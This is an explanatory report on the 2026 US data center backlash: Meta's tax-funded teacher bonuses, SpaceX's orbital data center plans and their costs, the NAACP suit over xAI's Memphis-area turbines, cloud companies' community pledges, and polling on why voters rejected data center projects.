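The money for the teachers' bonuses came from a local sales tax that the parish adopted in 1968, The Next Web found. Meta neither pledged the money nor paid it to the teachers. Building a data center requires large purchases of material and equipment, and when those purchases are taxable, a rural parish can suddenly collect far more than usual. The bonuses also depended on a decision to pass the proceeds on to teachers.

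Zuckerberg's letter accurately attributed the bonuses to increased tax revenue from Meta's investment and did not call them a gift. But the same passage counted the benefits of growing tax revenue as part of Meta's "community compact". That makes the compact sound more generous than it is, because a company has to pay tax on the taxable goods it buys whether or not it has promised anything.

The Next Web expects the money to stop when construction ends, while the data center will go on using power and water for many years. The $40 billion expansion should prolong construction, and perhaps the bonuses, but it would only postpone the drop in revenue. A school system that came to rely on the extra money for ordinary salaries could be in trouble later, so paying it out as bonuses is sensible.

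The parish's schools resisted a request for the bonus records until an attorney sent a letter, and the records took two months to obtain. Nothing indicates that Meta was involved. The delay is still awkward for the company, because other towns can't easily judge its best example if the local figures are hard to get.

Another town's schools would get a similar windfall only if they received a share of a sales tax that applied to the developer's purchases. A tax break on those purchases could shrink or eliminate the windfall. If Meta builds in Piqua, Amy Acton's decision on Ohio's frozen sales-tax break could change public revenue there by much more than the $8 million the company has offered.

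Meta prefers to talk about Louisiana, perhaps because the teachers' bonuses in Richland for a single year came to almost 14 times what Meta gives each year toward energy bills in Lebanon. But Meta has committed to the Lebanon payments for 20 years, while nobody has promised Richland's teachers a bonus next year.

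## Elon Musk's response and the case for data centers in orbit

Elon Musk reacted to the election in two posts on X shortly before 1:15 a.m. Eastern time on 4 November. In one he joked that his "election-interfering space lasers" had failed, according to Open Magazine's *‘My Space Lasers Didn’t Work’* (2026). In the other he said that data centers in space looked appealing. Neither post mentioned the ballot measures or Texas, where Abbott had already ordered a freeze on data center permits.

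Musk was speaking for himself and joking, so his remarks are weak evidence of what his company will do. His data centers belong to SpaceX, which took over xAI this year. SpaceX is not known to have made any statement about the vote between 4 November and early December, whether on where it builds, how it powers its sites or how it treats their neighbors.

Musk announced two more data centers in Southaven, Mississippi, just outside Memphis, the week before the election. Harress (2026), in *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven*, wrote on 5 November that Musk was "not backing down" there. The announcement came before the vote, so this was Harress's interpretation, but SpaceX is not known to have withdrawn the plan.

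Musk had also given $445.6 million to Republican causes through 14 October, almost 18 times what the Brockmans had given to Leading the Future. About $250 million went to congressional campaigns, including Ken Paxton's Senate run in Texas, according to an NBC News count cited by Open Magazine. Paxton lost, Republicans also lost the Texas governorship, and Democrats won control of Congress. The money backed a party, so it is weak evidence of what Musk wanted on data centers.

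### What SpaceX plans to launch

SpaceX was working on orbital data centers long before the election and Musk's post. In January, it asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites, to approve its plan, according to TechSpot's *FCC gives SpaceX the go-ahead to build a million-satellite data center network* (2026). The FCC approved it on 25 November, three weeks after the election.

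The license allows up to a million satellites, a constellation that SpaceX calls Starmind. Each would measure 70 to 75 meters and orbit at an altitude of 500 to 1,002 kilometers, according to Szondy (2026) in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*. SpaceX must have the first satellite in orbit by November 2033 and complete the constellation by November 2040, according to Neenan (2026) in *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers*.

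Musk expects to move much faster than those deadlines require. In February he predicted that within about five years SpaceX would be launching more AI computing every year than the total then running on Earth. The company was more careful in its May filing for a stock market listing, where it gave a goal of 100 gigawatts a year "over time", with no date. That annual goal is more than 12 times the size of the campus planned in Pike County.

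### How a data center in orbit would work

The main attraction of orbit is sunlight, which delivers 1,361 watts per square meter above the atmosphere, day and night, if the satellite stays out of Earth's shadow. Most satellites pass through the shadow. Nishball, Myana and Holbrook (2026) calculated in *To Boldly Go*, a study for the chip and data center research firm SemiAnalysis, that a satellite in an ordinary low orbit is in the sun only about 60 percent of the time. It would collect around 800 watts per square meter on average and need batteries able to run all its chips in the dark.

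A better choice is a sun-synchronous orbit, which shifts through the year to keep the same angle to the sun. A satellite that follows the line between day and night on Earth spends at most 35 minutes a day in shadow, so it can carry much smaller batteries. Nishball and colleagues give estimates of 100,000 to more than a million satellites for all low orbits combined, but the narrow band along the day-night line can hold only a small part of that. SpaceX may therefore have trouble fitting a million satellites there.

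Heat is the hardest engineering problem. Space is cold, but there is no air or water to carry heat away, so a satellite has to radiate it as infrared light. The heat that a surface can radiate is

P = εσAT⁴

where A is its area, T its temperature above absolute zero, σ a physical constant and ε a number up to 1 for how well the surface radiates. An ideal panel at 27°C sheds about 460 watts per square meter from each face, and at 60°C about 700. Running the chips hotter therefore saves a lot of radiator, though real panels do worse than this because they also absorb heat from the sun and Earth.

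The International Space Station's radiators cover 325 square meters and remove 70 kilowatts of heat, half of what one rack of Nvidia's recent AI chips gives off. At that rate, a one-gigawatt data center would need about 4.6 square kilometers of radiator. Newer designs are better than the station's 30-year-old technology, but radiators will still account for much of the size and weight of any orbital data center.

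Sending data is easier. A satellite passes over a given ground station for only five to seven minutes at a time, so most traffic would have to pass between satellites to reach one with a station in view. Nishball and colleagues put the delay at 30 to 80 milliseconds each way, which hardly matters to someone waiting several seconds for a chatbot's answer. Laser links to the ground can carry more data than radio, but clouds block them, so the network would need stations in many places. Training a large model would be harder than running one, because thousands of chips have to exchange data constantly and links between satellites are slower than cables inside a building.

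Repairs are a problem too. On the ground, 3 to 6 percent of the AI chips in a cluster fail each year in ways that need a technician. In orbit, the operator has to send up spares with the original chips or develop robots to do the work.

### Why it costs four times as much

Nishball and colleagues priced a cluster of 16 Nvidia B300 chips that draws 30.5 kilowatts, assuming it was deployed in 2026. The table gives their costs for using one chip for one hour.

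| Cost per chip-hour, 2026 | In orbit | On the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Servers and networking | $2.00 | $1.81 |
| The data center itself, including any launch | $6.29 | $0.36 |
| Operations, including electricity | $0.36 | $0.21 |
| Total | $8.64 | $2.37 |
| Total after allowing for faults and spares | $10.91 | $2.49 |

For the last row, they assumed that an orbital operator needs 20 percent more chips as spares and that radiation limits the cluster's availability to 95 percent. Multiplying $8.64 by 1.2 and dividing by 0.95 gives $10.91, about 4.4 times the cost on the ground.

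Free solar power helps little, because electricity is only part of the 21 cents for operations on the ground, and eliminating the bill would save less than a tenth of the total. The orbital cluster loses far more on the data center itself, which costs $3.1 million and lasts 5 years, compared with $382,000 and 15 years on the ground.

Launch accounts for $1.6 million of the $3.1 million, so cheaper rockets would help a lot. But even if launches were free and everything else stayed the same, the orbital cost would still be about $5.40 an hour before accounting for faults and spares, more than twice the cost on the ground.

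The forecast of equal costs around 2040 therefore depends on several improvements. Nishball and colleagues assume that launch prices fall from between $1,400 and $1,800 per kilogram on SpaceX's Falcon 9 to about $250 on its new rocket, Starship, and that solar panels and radiators also become much cheaper. They expect engineers to have largely solved the radiation and repair problems by then. They also assume that, from 2032, robots would extend a satellite's life to ten years, and that investors would stop demanding a higher return for the risk. They acknowledge that this is an optimistic case, which also includes very strong demand for AI. On these assumptions, data centers in orbit would cost only about 30 percent more than those on the ground by the early 2030s.

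Other estimates differ mainly on how far the gap will close. The consulting firm BCG puts the cost of orbit lower today, at 2.5 to 3 times the ground price, but expects it still to be about 1.5 times the ground price in a decade. It sees orbit as a supplement for special uses, such as data that may not cross a national border. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* is more favorable to SpaceX and argues that the case depends almost entirely on whether Starship becomes as reusable as Falcon. It finds that at a launch price of $250 per kilogram, solar power in orbit would cost the same as continuous off-grid power on Earth. However, energy is a small part of the total cost in SemiAnalysis's table.

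### SpaceX's counter-case

Musk's argument is about supply more than price. He expects shortages of power, gas turbines and permits on the ground to become so severe that orbit will be the cheapest place to run AI by about early 2029. SpaceX's filing also predicts that computing in space will make AI output more economical to produce. Musk has a large personal interest in the plan's success. According to Nishball and colleagues, he can earn up to 302 million SpaceX shares if the company reaches 100 terawatts a year of data centers beyond Earth, a thousand times the goal in the filing.

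SemiAnalysis modeled this view as the "Elon Musk case". In this scenario, new data center capacity on the ground peaks in 2028, then stays low for decades, while chip production keeps growing, helped by Terafab, a giant chip factory that Musk wants to build in Austin. Orbital costs come close to ground costs by the early 2030s, partly because building on the ground has become more expensive.

The November votes make it somewhat more plausible that restrictions on building on Earth will make data centers in space necessary. In June, Semafor's *The case for space data centers* (2026) had already named public backlash as a possible cause of such restrictions. But they would have to become far tighter than a few dozen local bans. Nishball and colleagues estimate that data center capacity outside China could grow from 89 gigawatts in 2026 to as much as 338 in 2030. They expect the main constraint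 for the next few years to be chips rather than sites, and a chip shortage would limit computing in orbit just as much.

The license also looks small compared with Musk's ambitions. A million satellites the size of SemiAnalysis's example would provide 30.5 gigawatts in total, less than a third of what SpaceX hopes to launch each year, so each satellite would have to be much more powerful.

Orbit has one clear political advantage in that no town can vote on it. SpaceX still needed federal permission, but the FCC granted it in less than a year, while connecting a large site to the US grid can take five to seven years. For the rest of this decade, though, almost all of SpaceX's computing will have to stay on the ground, where the company has a poor record.

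### The turbines outside Memphis

SpaceX's Colossus data centers, which run its AI model Grok, are in and around Memphis, on both sides of the Tennessee-Mississippi border. xAI powered Colossus 2 with gas turbines in Southaven to avoid waiting for the grid. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026) reports that xAI had 18 temporary turbines there in the summer of 2025 and 57 by June 2026.

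At the end of July, the company agreed with Mississippi's environmental regulator to remove all of its temporary turbines, which by then numbered 69 (Nguyen, 2026, *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*). By 31 August it had shut off 11 (SuperTalk Mississippi, 2026, *SpaceXAI shuts off 11 temporary turbines powering Southaven data center*). If those were the first it shut off, 58 remained, compared with 57 in June.

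The civil rights organization NAACP sued xAI on 14 April under the Clean Air Act, alleging that the company had installed 27 turbines without the required air permits. Earthjustice, which represents the NAACP, estimates in *NAACP Sues xAI for Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plant* that the plant could emit more than 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year, in an area that already fails national smog standards. Residents have separately proposed a class action over the plant's noise, according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises*.

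The NAACP is seeking penalties of up to $124,400 per day of violation, Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2026) reported. That comes to about $45 million a year, or more if the court counts several violations at once. Nishball and colleagues estimate that getting 200 megawatts running six months early is worth $400 million to $500 million to an AI company, so a fine alone might not deter anyone. In May, the NAACP also asked the court to stop the turbines until they had permits, the Mississippi Free Press reported. Such an order could hurt SpaceX much more than a fine.

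xAI argued that the turbines were "mobile" and therefore exempt, that the NAACP had no right to sue, and that such suits by private groups were unconstitutional. The federal government took the company's side and asked for the suit to be paused. In support of that request, xAI told an appeals court on 12 October that the US military was using Grok to choose targets in a current conflict.

Neither the Justice Department nor xAI has managed to end the NAACP's pollution suit over xAI's turbines. In October, Judge Debra Brown let the department join the suit but rejected its claim that it had the power to dismiss the case, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). The department tried again on 23 October with a complaint asking the court to declare that the suit could not continue over the department's objection. On 30 October, four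 days before the election, Brown denied xAI's motion to dismiss and rejected all three of the company's arguments, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026).

No later ruling is known as of early December. Brown has not decided whether the company broke the law, and the government's appeal could still interrupt the case.

Colossus 2 has connected to the grid of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federally owned utility for the region. Focal News' *Musk's Colossus 2 AI Data Center Now Drawing Power From TVA Grid* (2026) reported on 1 December that this adds nearly a gigawatt of demand. The connection should make the temporary turbines easier to remove, but it also gives the utility's other customers reason to worry about their bills.

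## How Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle responded

Before the election, the four cloud companies and Meta expected to spend more than $700 billion on US data centers this year, according to *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand* (Levy, 2026). OpenAI also rents computing from cloud companies, so the cloud companies' promises matter at sites that OpenAI's November compact doesn't cover.

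The companies made most of those promises before the vote. Curi wrote that Amazon, Google and Microsoft had begun working on a new approach to public approval before election day. *Facing pushback on data centers, tech giants are promising hosts more money* (Levy and Huamani, 2026) is the most complete survey of their offers. It was published 12 days before the vote. The table combines that survey with other accounts of the main programs.

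| Company | Announced | Money | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 2 October 2026 | More than $1 billion over five years | Publish energy and water use every year; use cleaner backup generators; stop using NDAs with government agencies |
| Google | By October 2026 | $1 billion in total by the end of 2027 | Pay full property taxes on land and buildings at new campuses; stop requiring officials to sign NDAs |
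| Microsoft | January 2026 | Depends on its electricity use | Ask for electricity rates that cover the full cost of new power plants, power lines and grid upgrades |
| Oracle, with Vantage | By January 2026 | Depends on its electricity use | Pay a dedicated electricity rate at a Wisconsin site |

### Amazon

Of the four companies, Amazon had the largest known losses on 3 November. Nissley reported that Trenton's vote blocked the annexation of 600 acres for an Amazon project. Sunbury's size limit threatened another, which EconoTimes' *U.S. Voters Weigh 41 Local Measures That Could Limit Data Center Growth* (2026) put at $2 billion.

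Eleven days after the vote, Sunbury's lawyers were still working out whether the limit applied to Amazon, according to The Columbus Focal's *Sunbury Voters' Data Center Ban Leaves Amazon Project in Limbo* (2026). Trey Dockendorf, a resident who supported the limit, argued that it should stop the project because the city had not approved a development agreement. If he is right, Amazon has a weaker claim in Sunbury than Meta has in Piqua, where the city signed agreements before the vote. Sunbury's city manager, Daryl Hennessy, described the limit as 25 megawatts "per month", an odd unit because megawatts already measure the rate of energy use. He may have misspoken, but if the charter uses the same words, lawyers could dispute what the limit means.

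Amazon does not appear to have commented on either result. Its announcements since then have been about community work near its data centers. On 6 November, Amazon and local partners opened two rooms for technology lessons in Washington Court House, Ohio, and on Veterans Day employees in Mississippi served meals to veterans. Amazon probably planned both events well before the election, so they are weak evidence of how it reacted to the results.

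Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, announced the $1 billion October program in a blog post. *Amazon to invest $1B into data center communities amid backlash* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reported that Amazon had already spent more than $1 billion over three years in places with many of its data centers. That is at least $330 million a year, compared with a little over $200 million a year under the new program. The two figures may count different things, and Levy and Huamani described the new money as an addition to existing spending on schools, charities and job training. But if the new money replaces the earlier spending, communities could receive less than before.

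The money will go to free community college, training in skilled trades and home energy upgrades in counties with data centers, according to *Amazon launches new data center commitments* (Capelouto, 2026). Amazon has given the most detail about the college program in Virginia, where it is providing tens of millions of dollars to cover costs that financial aid does not at eight community colleges, including fees, books and equipment such as work boots. Students can train for jobs in health care or teaching as well as technology, so the program could help families who have no interest in working at a data center. Amazon's post about the program is undated, but its place among the company's other news suggests it appeared around the time of the election.

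Garman also used the October post to argue against restrictions. With more than 100 moratoriums under consideration across the country, he warned that the US "could be writing its own losing ticket" in the international race to build AI. In July, another Amazon executive, Shannon Kellogg, had said that calls for moratoriums often reflected wider questions about affordability, growth and infrastructure (Kellogg, 2026, *Shannon Kellogg Full Transcript 7.31.26*). That explanation fits the October program, which would help with college and home heating costs, but it fits Sunbury less well. Dockendorf's main objection there was that the site is "literally next door to some homes", which the program would not change.

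Amazon's strongest commitments are in its contracts with two Indiana utilities. It guarantees to pay one of them, Indiana Michigan Power, for at least 80 percent of the demand it has forecast, even if it uses less. If Amazon forecast 1,000 megawatts and used only 300, it would still pay for 800. The utility's other customers might have to cover some of the remaining 200, although Amazon says it absorbs the cost when it uses less than expected. The contract is binding and specifies a minimum payment, unlike the "financial assurances" in OpenAI's compact.

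Indiana Michigan Power also announced cuts in household bills of 3.6 percent in May and a further 5 percent in August, which Amazon attributes partly to revenue from large users such as data centers. Amazon's agreement with the other utility, NIPSCO, could add up to 3 gigawatts of capacity and save customers an estimated $1.25 billion over 15 years. These figures come from Amazon, which has an interest in them, but they show how a data center could lower other people's bills. If a large customer pays more than it costs to serve, the difference can go toward power lines and other equipment that everyone uses.

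In June, Amazon sent Texas governor Greg Abbott a letter saying that it paid all of its energy infrastructure costs, and it repeated the point publicly after Abbott's office mentioned the letter. Earlier in the year, Amazon had signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a set of promises to protect other customers from the cost of data centers. Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, so Amazon will now have to persuade her.

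Amazon's planned campus near Glen Rose, Texas, beside the Comanche Peak nuclear plant, could be affected. The plant would supply the campus through dedicated power lines. The cooling water would come from a reservoir too salty for drinking, and Amazon says it would need water only about 16 percent of the year. These plans answer many of the usual complaints about water. Complaints about electricity are harder to answer, because the plant is already running and other Texans can't buy the power it sells to Amazon.

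Amazon has also given in to local opposition without a ballot measure. Before the election, it dropped plans for four data centers in Northern Virginia, and the land will go to housing and other uses, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon bows to local backlash over AI data centers*.

### Google

Google's $1 billion is hard to compare with Amazon's pledge. Amazon promised an amount for the next five years, while Google said its investments in local programs would reach $1 billion by the end of 2027. Google's total therefore appears to include money it has already spent, and a town would need to know how much Google has left to spend.

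Google's promise to pay full property tax on the land and buildings of every new campus may be worth more. However, as Levy and Huamani describe it, the promise does not mention the computers inside, which are usually worth far more than the building. Nishball and colleagues calculated that servers and networking made up about three-quarters of the cost of a data center on the ground. The promise also does not cover sales tax. Nearly 40 states exempt data centers from it, which saves their owners billions of dollars a year.

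The Verge reported that Google has also made five commitments on water, including a goal to replenish more than its data centers use. The company could meet that goal without replenishing any particular town's supply.

Twelve days before the election, Devi Thomas, Google's head of community development, told Levy and Huamani that she would not call the resistance a "backlash". She said instead that communities often had questions and that it was important to consult them early. The election results make this look complacent. Kathryn Hoffman, whose environmental group has sued over two possible Google data centers in Minnesota, said she saw more public relations from the company but no more disclosure of critical details.

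### Microsoft

Microsoft has two programs that are easy to confuse. One is its Datacenter Community Pledge, which appears to date from 2024. According to a list kept by the GitHub user pranava0x0, the pledge commits Microsoft to community prosperity, local environmental work, job skills and earning trust. These commitments are so broad that it would be difficult to show Microsoft had broken any of them.

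The January 2026 plan, Community-First AI Infrastructure, is more specific. Microsoft said it would ask utilities and regulators to charge its AI data centers enough to cover the full cost of the generation, transmission and grid upgrades they need, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Joins Microsoft in Pledging Data Centers Will Not Shift Energy Costs*. Microsoft presented the plan ten months before the vote as a response to political and community opposition.

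The weak point is that Microsoft can only ask, because state regulators usually decide what a utility may charge. Regulators have to estimate which costs a new customer causes. If a power line serves both a data center and a growing suburb, for example, they have to decide how to split the cost. Senate Democrats argued in an October report that Microsoft and other large companies were still not paying the whole cost of the grid expansion they need.

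Sherwood News' *As public pushback against data centers grows* noted that the plan mostly formalized what Microsoft was already doing, but predicted that this would give competitors a model. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said much the same about power at Davos that month: "We don't expect other people to pay for us."

Microsoft has offered less than Google on taxes. Levy and Huamani reported that Microsoft had pointed to a couple of local tax breaks it would give up, while Google's promise applies to all of its new campuses.

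### Oracle

Oracle's known commitments are tied to particular sites, often ones it is building for OpenAI. In Wisconsin, Oracle and the developer Vantage are working with the utility WEC Energy Group on new solar power and battery storage. Oracle and Vantage will pay for it through a separate electricity rate meant to protect existing customers. Microsoft wants regulators to set up roughly the same arrangement for all of its AI data centers.

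Oracle also faces a dispute over water in drought-stricken New Mexico, which paying full price for electricity won't settle. Oracle and OpenAI are building Project Jupiter there, a $165 billion complex near the Mexican border. The Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, has challenged the state's approval of wells that would supply the project with millions of gallons of water. According to Levy, the group says the state ignored its own rules on notifying the public.

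Oracle also made its clearest remarks about delays before the vote. In September, executives told investors that the company did not assume every project would be on time, that it had backup options and that it opened large campuses in phases. Clay Magouyrk, one of its two chief executives, said, "All of our eggs are not in a single basket," Herrera reported.

Backup sites should help if one town rejects a data center. But Oracle has more than $125 billion in debt and similar obligations, and must pay interest whether or not a data center opens on schedule. A long delay could therefore hurt Oracle more than a company that can pay for construction out of its profits.

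### Trade groups and allies

The Data Center Coalition, a trade association whose members include the largest technology companies, does not appear to have issued a joint statement on the results. It had spent more than $10 million on advertisements in 10 states before the election. The data center company QTS and Build American AI, a group that does not disclose its donors, ran their own campaigns. The results are not encouraging for this kind of advertising, but it is impossible to tell whether the advertisements reduced any of the margins without knowing where they ran.

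NetChoice, another trade group, made the economic case in *Amazon’s $10 Billion Missouri Campus Shows What Communities Win*, arguing that data centers are "economic engines" and that hostile coverage was leading officials to slow approvals. Its example was the $10 billion campus Amazon planned in Montgomery County, Missouri. Shortly before the election, Amazon's community fund there gave $150,000 to 16 local organizations, including a food pantry and a school robotics program. The grants are tiny compared with the project, though the county can expect much more from taxes and jobs.

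The building trades unions may be the companies' most useful allies. Levy found that union members often come to crowded council meetings and answer complaints about data centers, which technology executives rarely do. Union members are also more credible than advertisements about construction work, because many of them are doing that work.

On 21 October President Trump, who supports the build-out, urged the companies to pay communities a "dividend" if they wanted data centers to be popular. None of the programs in the table includes a regular cash payment to every resident.

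### Why established builders might lose less

Restrictions on new data centers could help companies that already have a lot of them. If permits become harder to get, a site that already has permits and a grid connection becomes more valuable, and its owner may be able to charge more for the computing it rents out. A new competitor would have trouble catching up because of the long wait for a grid connection. Companies that rent much of their computing, such as OpenAI, could pay more.

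Curi wrote that the concessions voters want would make data centers more expensive, but that building more slowly could make the extra cost easier to absorb. Baron Fung, an analyst at the market research firm Dell'Oro Group, told Herrera that companies might move projects in response to opposition and would have to take on more of the financial and energy burden. A company with sites in many states can do both more easily, because it has more places to move projects to and more revenue to cover the costs.

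The scarcity argument assumes that demand will be strong and that the new rules won't apply to existing sites. If customers want less computing than the companies expect, a grid connection is worth less, even if new ones are hard to get. Towns that ban new data centers usually leave running ones alone, but higher electricity rates or the repeal of a tax break could apply to both.

The biggest difficulty is that the established companies are also the ones trying to build the most. Suppose a company has 4 gigawatts running and restrictions stop it from adding another 1. To match the revenue it would have had with 5, it would need 25 percent more from each gigawatt it has. Its profit would fall by less than its revenue, because it would save the potentially enormous cost of building the fifth. Still, scarcity would have to raise prices a lot before a company that wanted to grow was better off.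 Goldman Sachs estimates that states likely to restrict data centers hold about 45 percent of planned US capacity, according to Stanciuc, so the losses could be large.

Trenton's new limit should keep competitors from building large sites, but it also blocked the annexation for Amazon's project. Even a builder that has started work may not be safe, since Nissley thought the vote put the data center Prologis is building there in doubt. The claim that established builders will lose less than newcomers is therefore more convincing than the claim that they will gain.

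Oracle fits the argument less well than the others. It has its own large sites and grid connections, but much of its growth depends on unfinished campuses, which it has borrowed heavily to build.

### What share prices can show

Shares in Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet, reportedly rose after the election, but this is weak evidence for the scarcity argument. The Nasdaq Composite index fell 5.5 percent on 5 November. The three companies make up a large part of the index, so a fall of that size would be unlikely unless at least some of them fell too.

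Neither day is a good test of the argument, which predicts that established builders will do better than newcomers, because both could rise or fall together. A better test would compare the cloud companies with developers that still need land and permits, using how each company's shares moved relative to the market. For example, if a share that normally follows the index fell 4 percent on a day when the index fell 5.5 percent, it did 1.5 points better than expected.

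Even then, the cause would be hard to identify. The election also changed control of Congress, which affects taxes and much else. Investors may have liked the prospect of restrictions, since many worry that the companies are spending too much on data centers. Amazon and Microsoft also have large businesses besides AI, so a small change in their share prices can have little to do with where they are allowed to build.

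The fall on 5 November also had several possible causes. Reuters (November 2026) reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* that investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory would slow construction. At least some investors therefore saw restrictions as a threat to the industry, but they could still have expected Amazon, Google and Microsoft to cope better than most.

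## Whether voters rejected data centers or the party in power

What the companies should do next depends partly on why people voted against data centers. On the day that data centers lost almost every local measure, Democrats won both houses of Congress, and some in the technology industry concluded that voters were angry with President Trump rather than with technology. If they are right, a company could keep its plans and wait for the anger to pass. But if voters objected to the data centers themselves, a new president won't end the opposition, and the company will have to change what it builds or where.

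Both readings can be partly right, because most Americans had no data center measure on their ballots and could only choose between candidates who disagreed about many other things. The evidence is strong that the local votes were about data centers, but much weaker that the issue decided the bigger races.

### The two readings

Adam Kovacevich runs Chamber of Progress, a trade group formed with backing from Google, Amazon, Meta and Apple. He said, "Let's not confuse an anti-Trump wave with an anti-tech mandate" (Ars Technica, *Big Tech claims voters' AI backlash is anti-Trump, not anti-tech*, November 2026). His main evidence was that Democratic candidates for governor who opposed data center bans won more often than those who supported bans (quoted in Landymore, *Tech Industry in Denial That the Midterms Show Everyone Hates Them*, 2026).

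That comparison is weak because the candidates ran in very different states. A Democrat in a safe state could oppose a ban and win easily, while Gina Hinojosa had to unseat a Republican in Texas. It would be better to compare how far each candidate beat the usual Democratic vote in their state. Chamber of Progress had also interpreted the previous year's elections in the industry's favor, calling Democratic victories in New Jersey and Virginia evidence of the power of "tech optimism", according to Pluribus News' *Big Tech friends, foes trumpet vastly different election takeaways* (2025).

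Still, Democrats had several other reasons to expect a good year. Garofalo (2026), in *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results*, listed high prices, the war in Iran and the usual midterm losses of the president's party. Garofalo, a critic of corporate subsidies who thinks data centers mattered, was not making excuses for the industry.

Brad Carson, a co-founder of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation, called the result "an AI earthquake". He said voters had sent "a clear message that they want rules for AI and data centers" (Curi, 2026, *What we just witnessed was an AI earthquake*). Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the state's RAISE Act on AI safety, told Curi that AI had made its "official debut" as the biggest issue in American politics. Both men have as much at stake in how the vote is interpreted as Kovacevich does.

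Others see no sense in separating Trump from the technology companies. Koebler (2026), in *'There Is One Fight'*, argued that the companies' leaders had spent two years flattering Trump, who let them do as they liked, and that voters rejected the whole arrangement. On that view, the companies would have to change their politics as well as improve their projects. California is an awkward case for Koebler, because a 5 percent wealth tax on billionaires appeared to be heading for defeat there. Technology leaders had paid for much of the opposition, but prominent Democrats, including Governor Gavin Newsom, also opposed the tax.

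### What voters told pollsters

NBC's exit poll and CBS both found that 76 percent of voters opposed a data center in their community, and the AP found about three-quarters, according to Lundry's *Data Center Doldrums* (2026). Lundry also reports that CBS found opposition among 87 percent of Democrats, 78 percent of independents and 62 percent of Republicans. Most of those Republicans still voted for Republican candidates, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), so their opposition is hard to explain as a protest against Trump.

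Republican opposition also predated the election. In August, University of Massachusetts researchers surveyed 1,000 adults and found that 76 percent of Democrats, 67 percent of independents and 52 percent of Republicans opposed local data centers. They described the results in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026).

Another NBC figure is harder to interpret because voters could give high ratings to many issues at once. When voters rated how much AI and data centers mattered to their vote for Congress, 23 percent called the issue crucial and 33 percent called it a major factor, a total of 56 percent. Including people who gave it less weight, 87 percent called it a factor, with Democrats heavily represented, according to DCD's *NBC exit poll*. By the same measure, government corruption scored 90 percent, the cost of living 89, the war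 in Iran 74 and immigration enforcement 73.

Small changes in wording can change such numbers a lot. In a survey that Lundry describes, TrueDot.ai randomly split 1,952 registered voters into two halves. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57 percent answered "a lot" or "some". It asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. In that half, 33 percent said data centers had influenced their vote.

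OpenAI paid for the survey and would probably have preferred the lower number. But both halves of the sample had the same sponsor and answered in the same week, so the wording most likely explains the 24-point gap. NBC's 56 percent may therefore include many people who would have said no if the pollsters had first asked whether the issue mattered.

At the other extreme, only 3 percent of TrueDot's respondents named data centers as the most important issue in their vote, which put it 14th of 15. NBC's own October poll also found 3 percent when it asked about the most important issue facing the country. This kind of question probably understates how much data centers mattered to voters. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) pointed out that voters' main worry about data centers is electricity prices, and someone worried about those might well choose the cost of living. In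 TrueDot's survey, higher electricity bills were the most common concern about data centers, at 23 percent, ahead of harms from AI itself at 15 percent.

Exit polls have a more basic limit because voters are explaining a choice they have already made. A lifelong Democrat who dislikes data centers may sincerely call them a major factor but would have voted Democratic anyway. To tell whether the issue affected the election, pollsters would need to identify people who switched parties or turned out because of it, which none of these questions does.

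### Republican towns in Ohio

Votes in Republican areas are a more direct test, because the restrictions should have failed there if people had simply voted on party lines. In 2024 Trump won about three-quarters of the vote in Clinton County, which contains Wilmington, about two-thirds in Defiance County, and more than 60 percent in the counties that contain Trenton and Pataskala. Majorities in all four places voted against data centers.

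Republicans did worse in Ohio this year than in 2024, so the 2024 figures need adjusting. Trump carried the state by 11 points, while the Democrat Sherrod Brown won its Senate race in November by about five. The Republican share of the vote therefore fell by about eight points, which the table subtracts from Trump's share in each county. The last column shows the smallest share of Republicans who could have voted against data centers, calculated by assuming that every vote in their favor came from a Republican.

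| Town | Trump's share in its county, 2024 | Estimated Republican share, 2026 | Share siding with data centers | Minimum share of Republicans against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilmington | About 75% | 67% | 20% | 70% |
| Trenton | About 62% | 54% | 20% | 63% |
| Pataskala | About 64% | 56% | 26% | 53% |
| Defiance | About 67% | 59% | 35% | 40% |

These estimates are rough because a town can vote differently from the rest of its county. Wilmington and Defiance are county seats and may be less Republican than the countryside around them. But even if Wilmington was ten points less Republican than the table assumes, at least 65 percent of its Republicans must have voted against the rezonings. The real shares are probably higher, since some Democrats presumably voted for the rezonings.

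Wilmington voters overturned the four rezonings even though the developer's deal had reportedly fallen apart over the summer.

The wording of the measures also suggests that voters were rejecting data centers more than the party in power. Lundry, whose list has 47 election-day measures compared with Ballotpedia's 41, found that the restrictive side averaged 76 percent where the ballot used the words "data center" and 64 percent where it did not. Votes on particular projects averaged 79 percent against, while procedural rules that never mentioned data centers got 51 percent. The measures were in different towns, so wording may not explain all of the difference. But voters who mainly wanted to punish Trump's party would probably have cared less about the type of measure.

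The Ohio results don't show that Republicans everywhere feel this strongly. Towns usually vote on data centers because somebody there has organized against one, and all the measures on Lundry's list drew only about 260,000 votes. The CBS figure of 62 percent is a better guide to the country as a whole.

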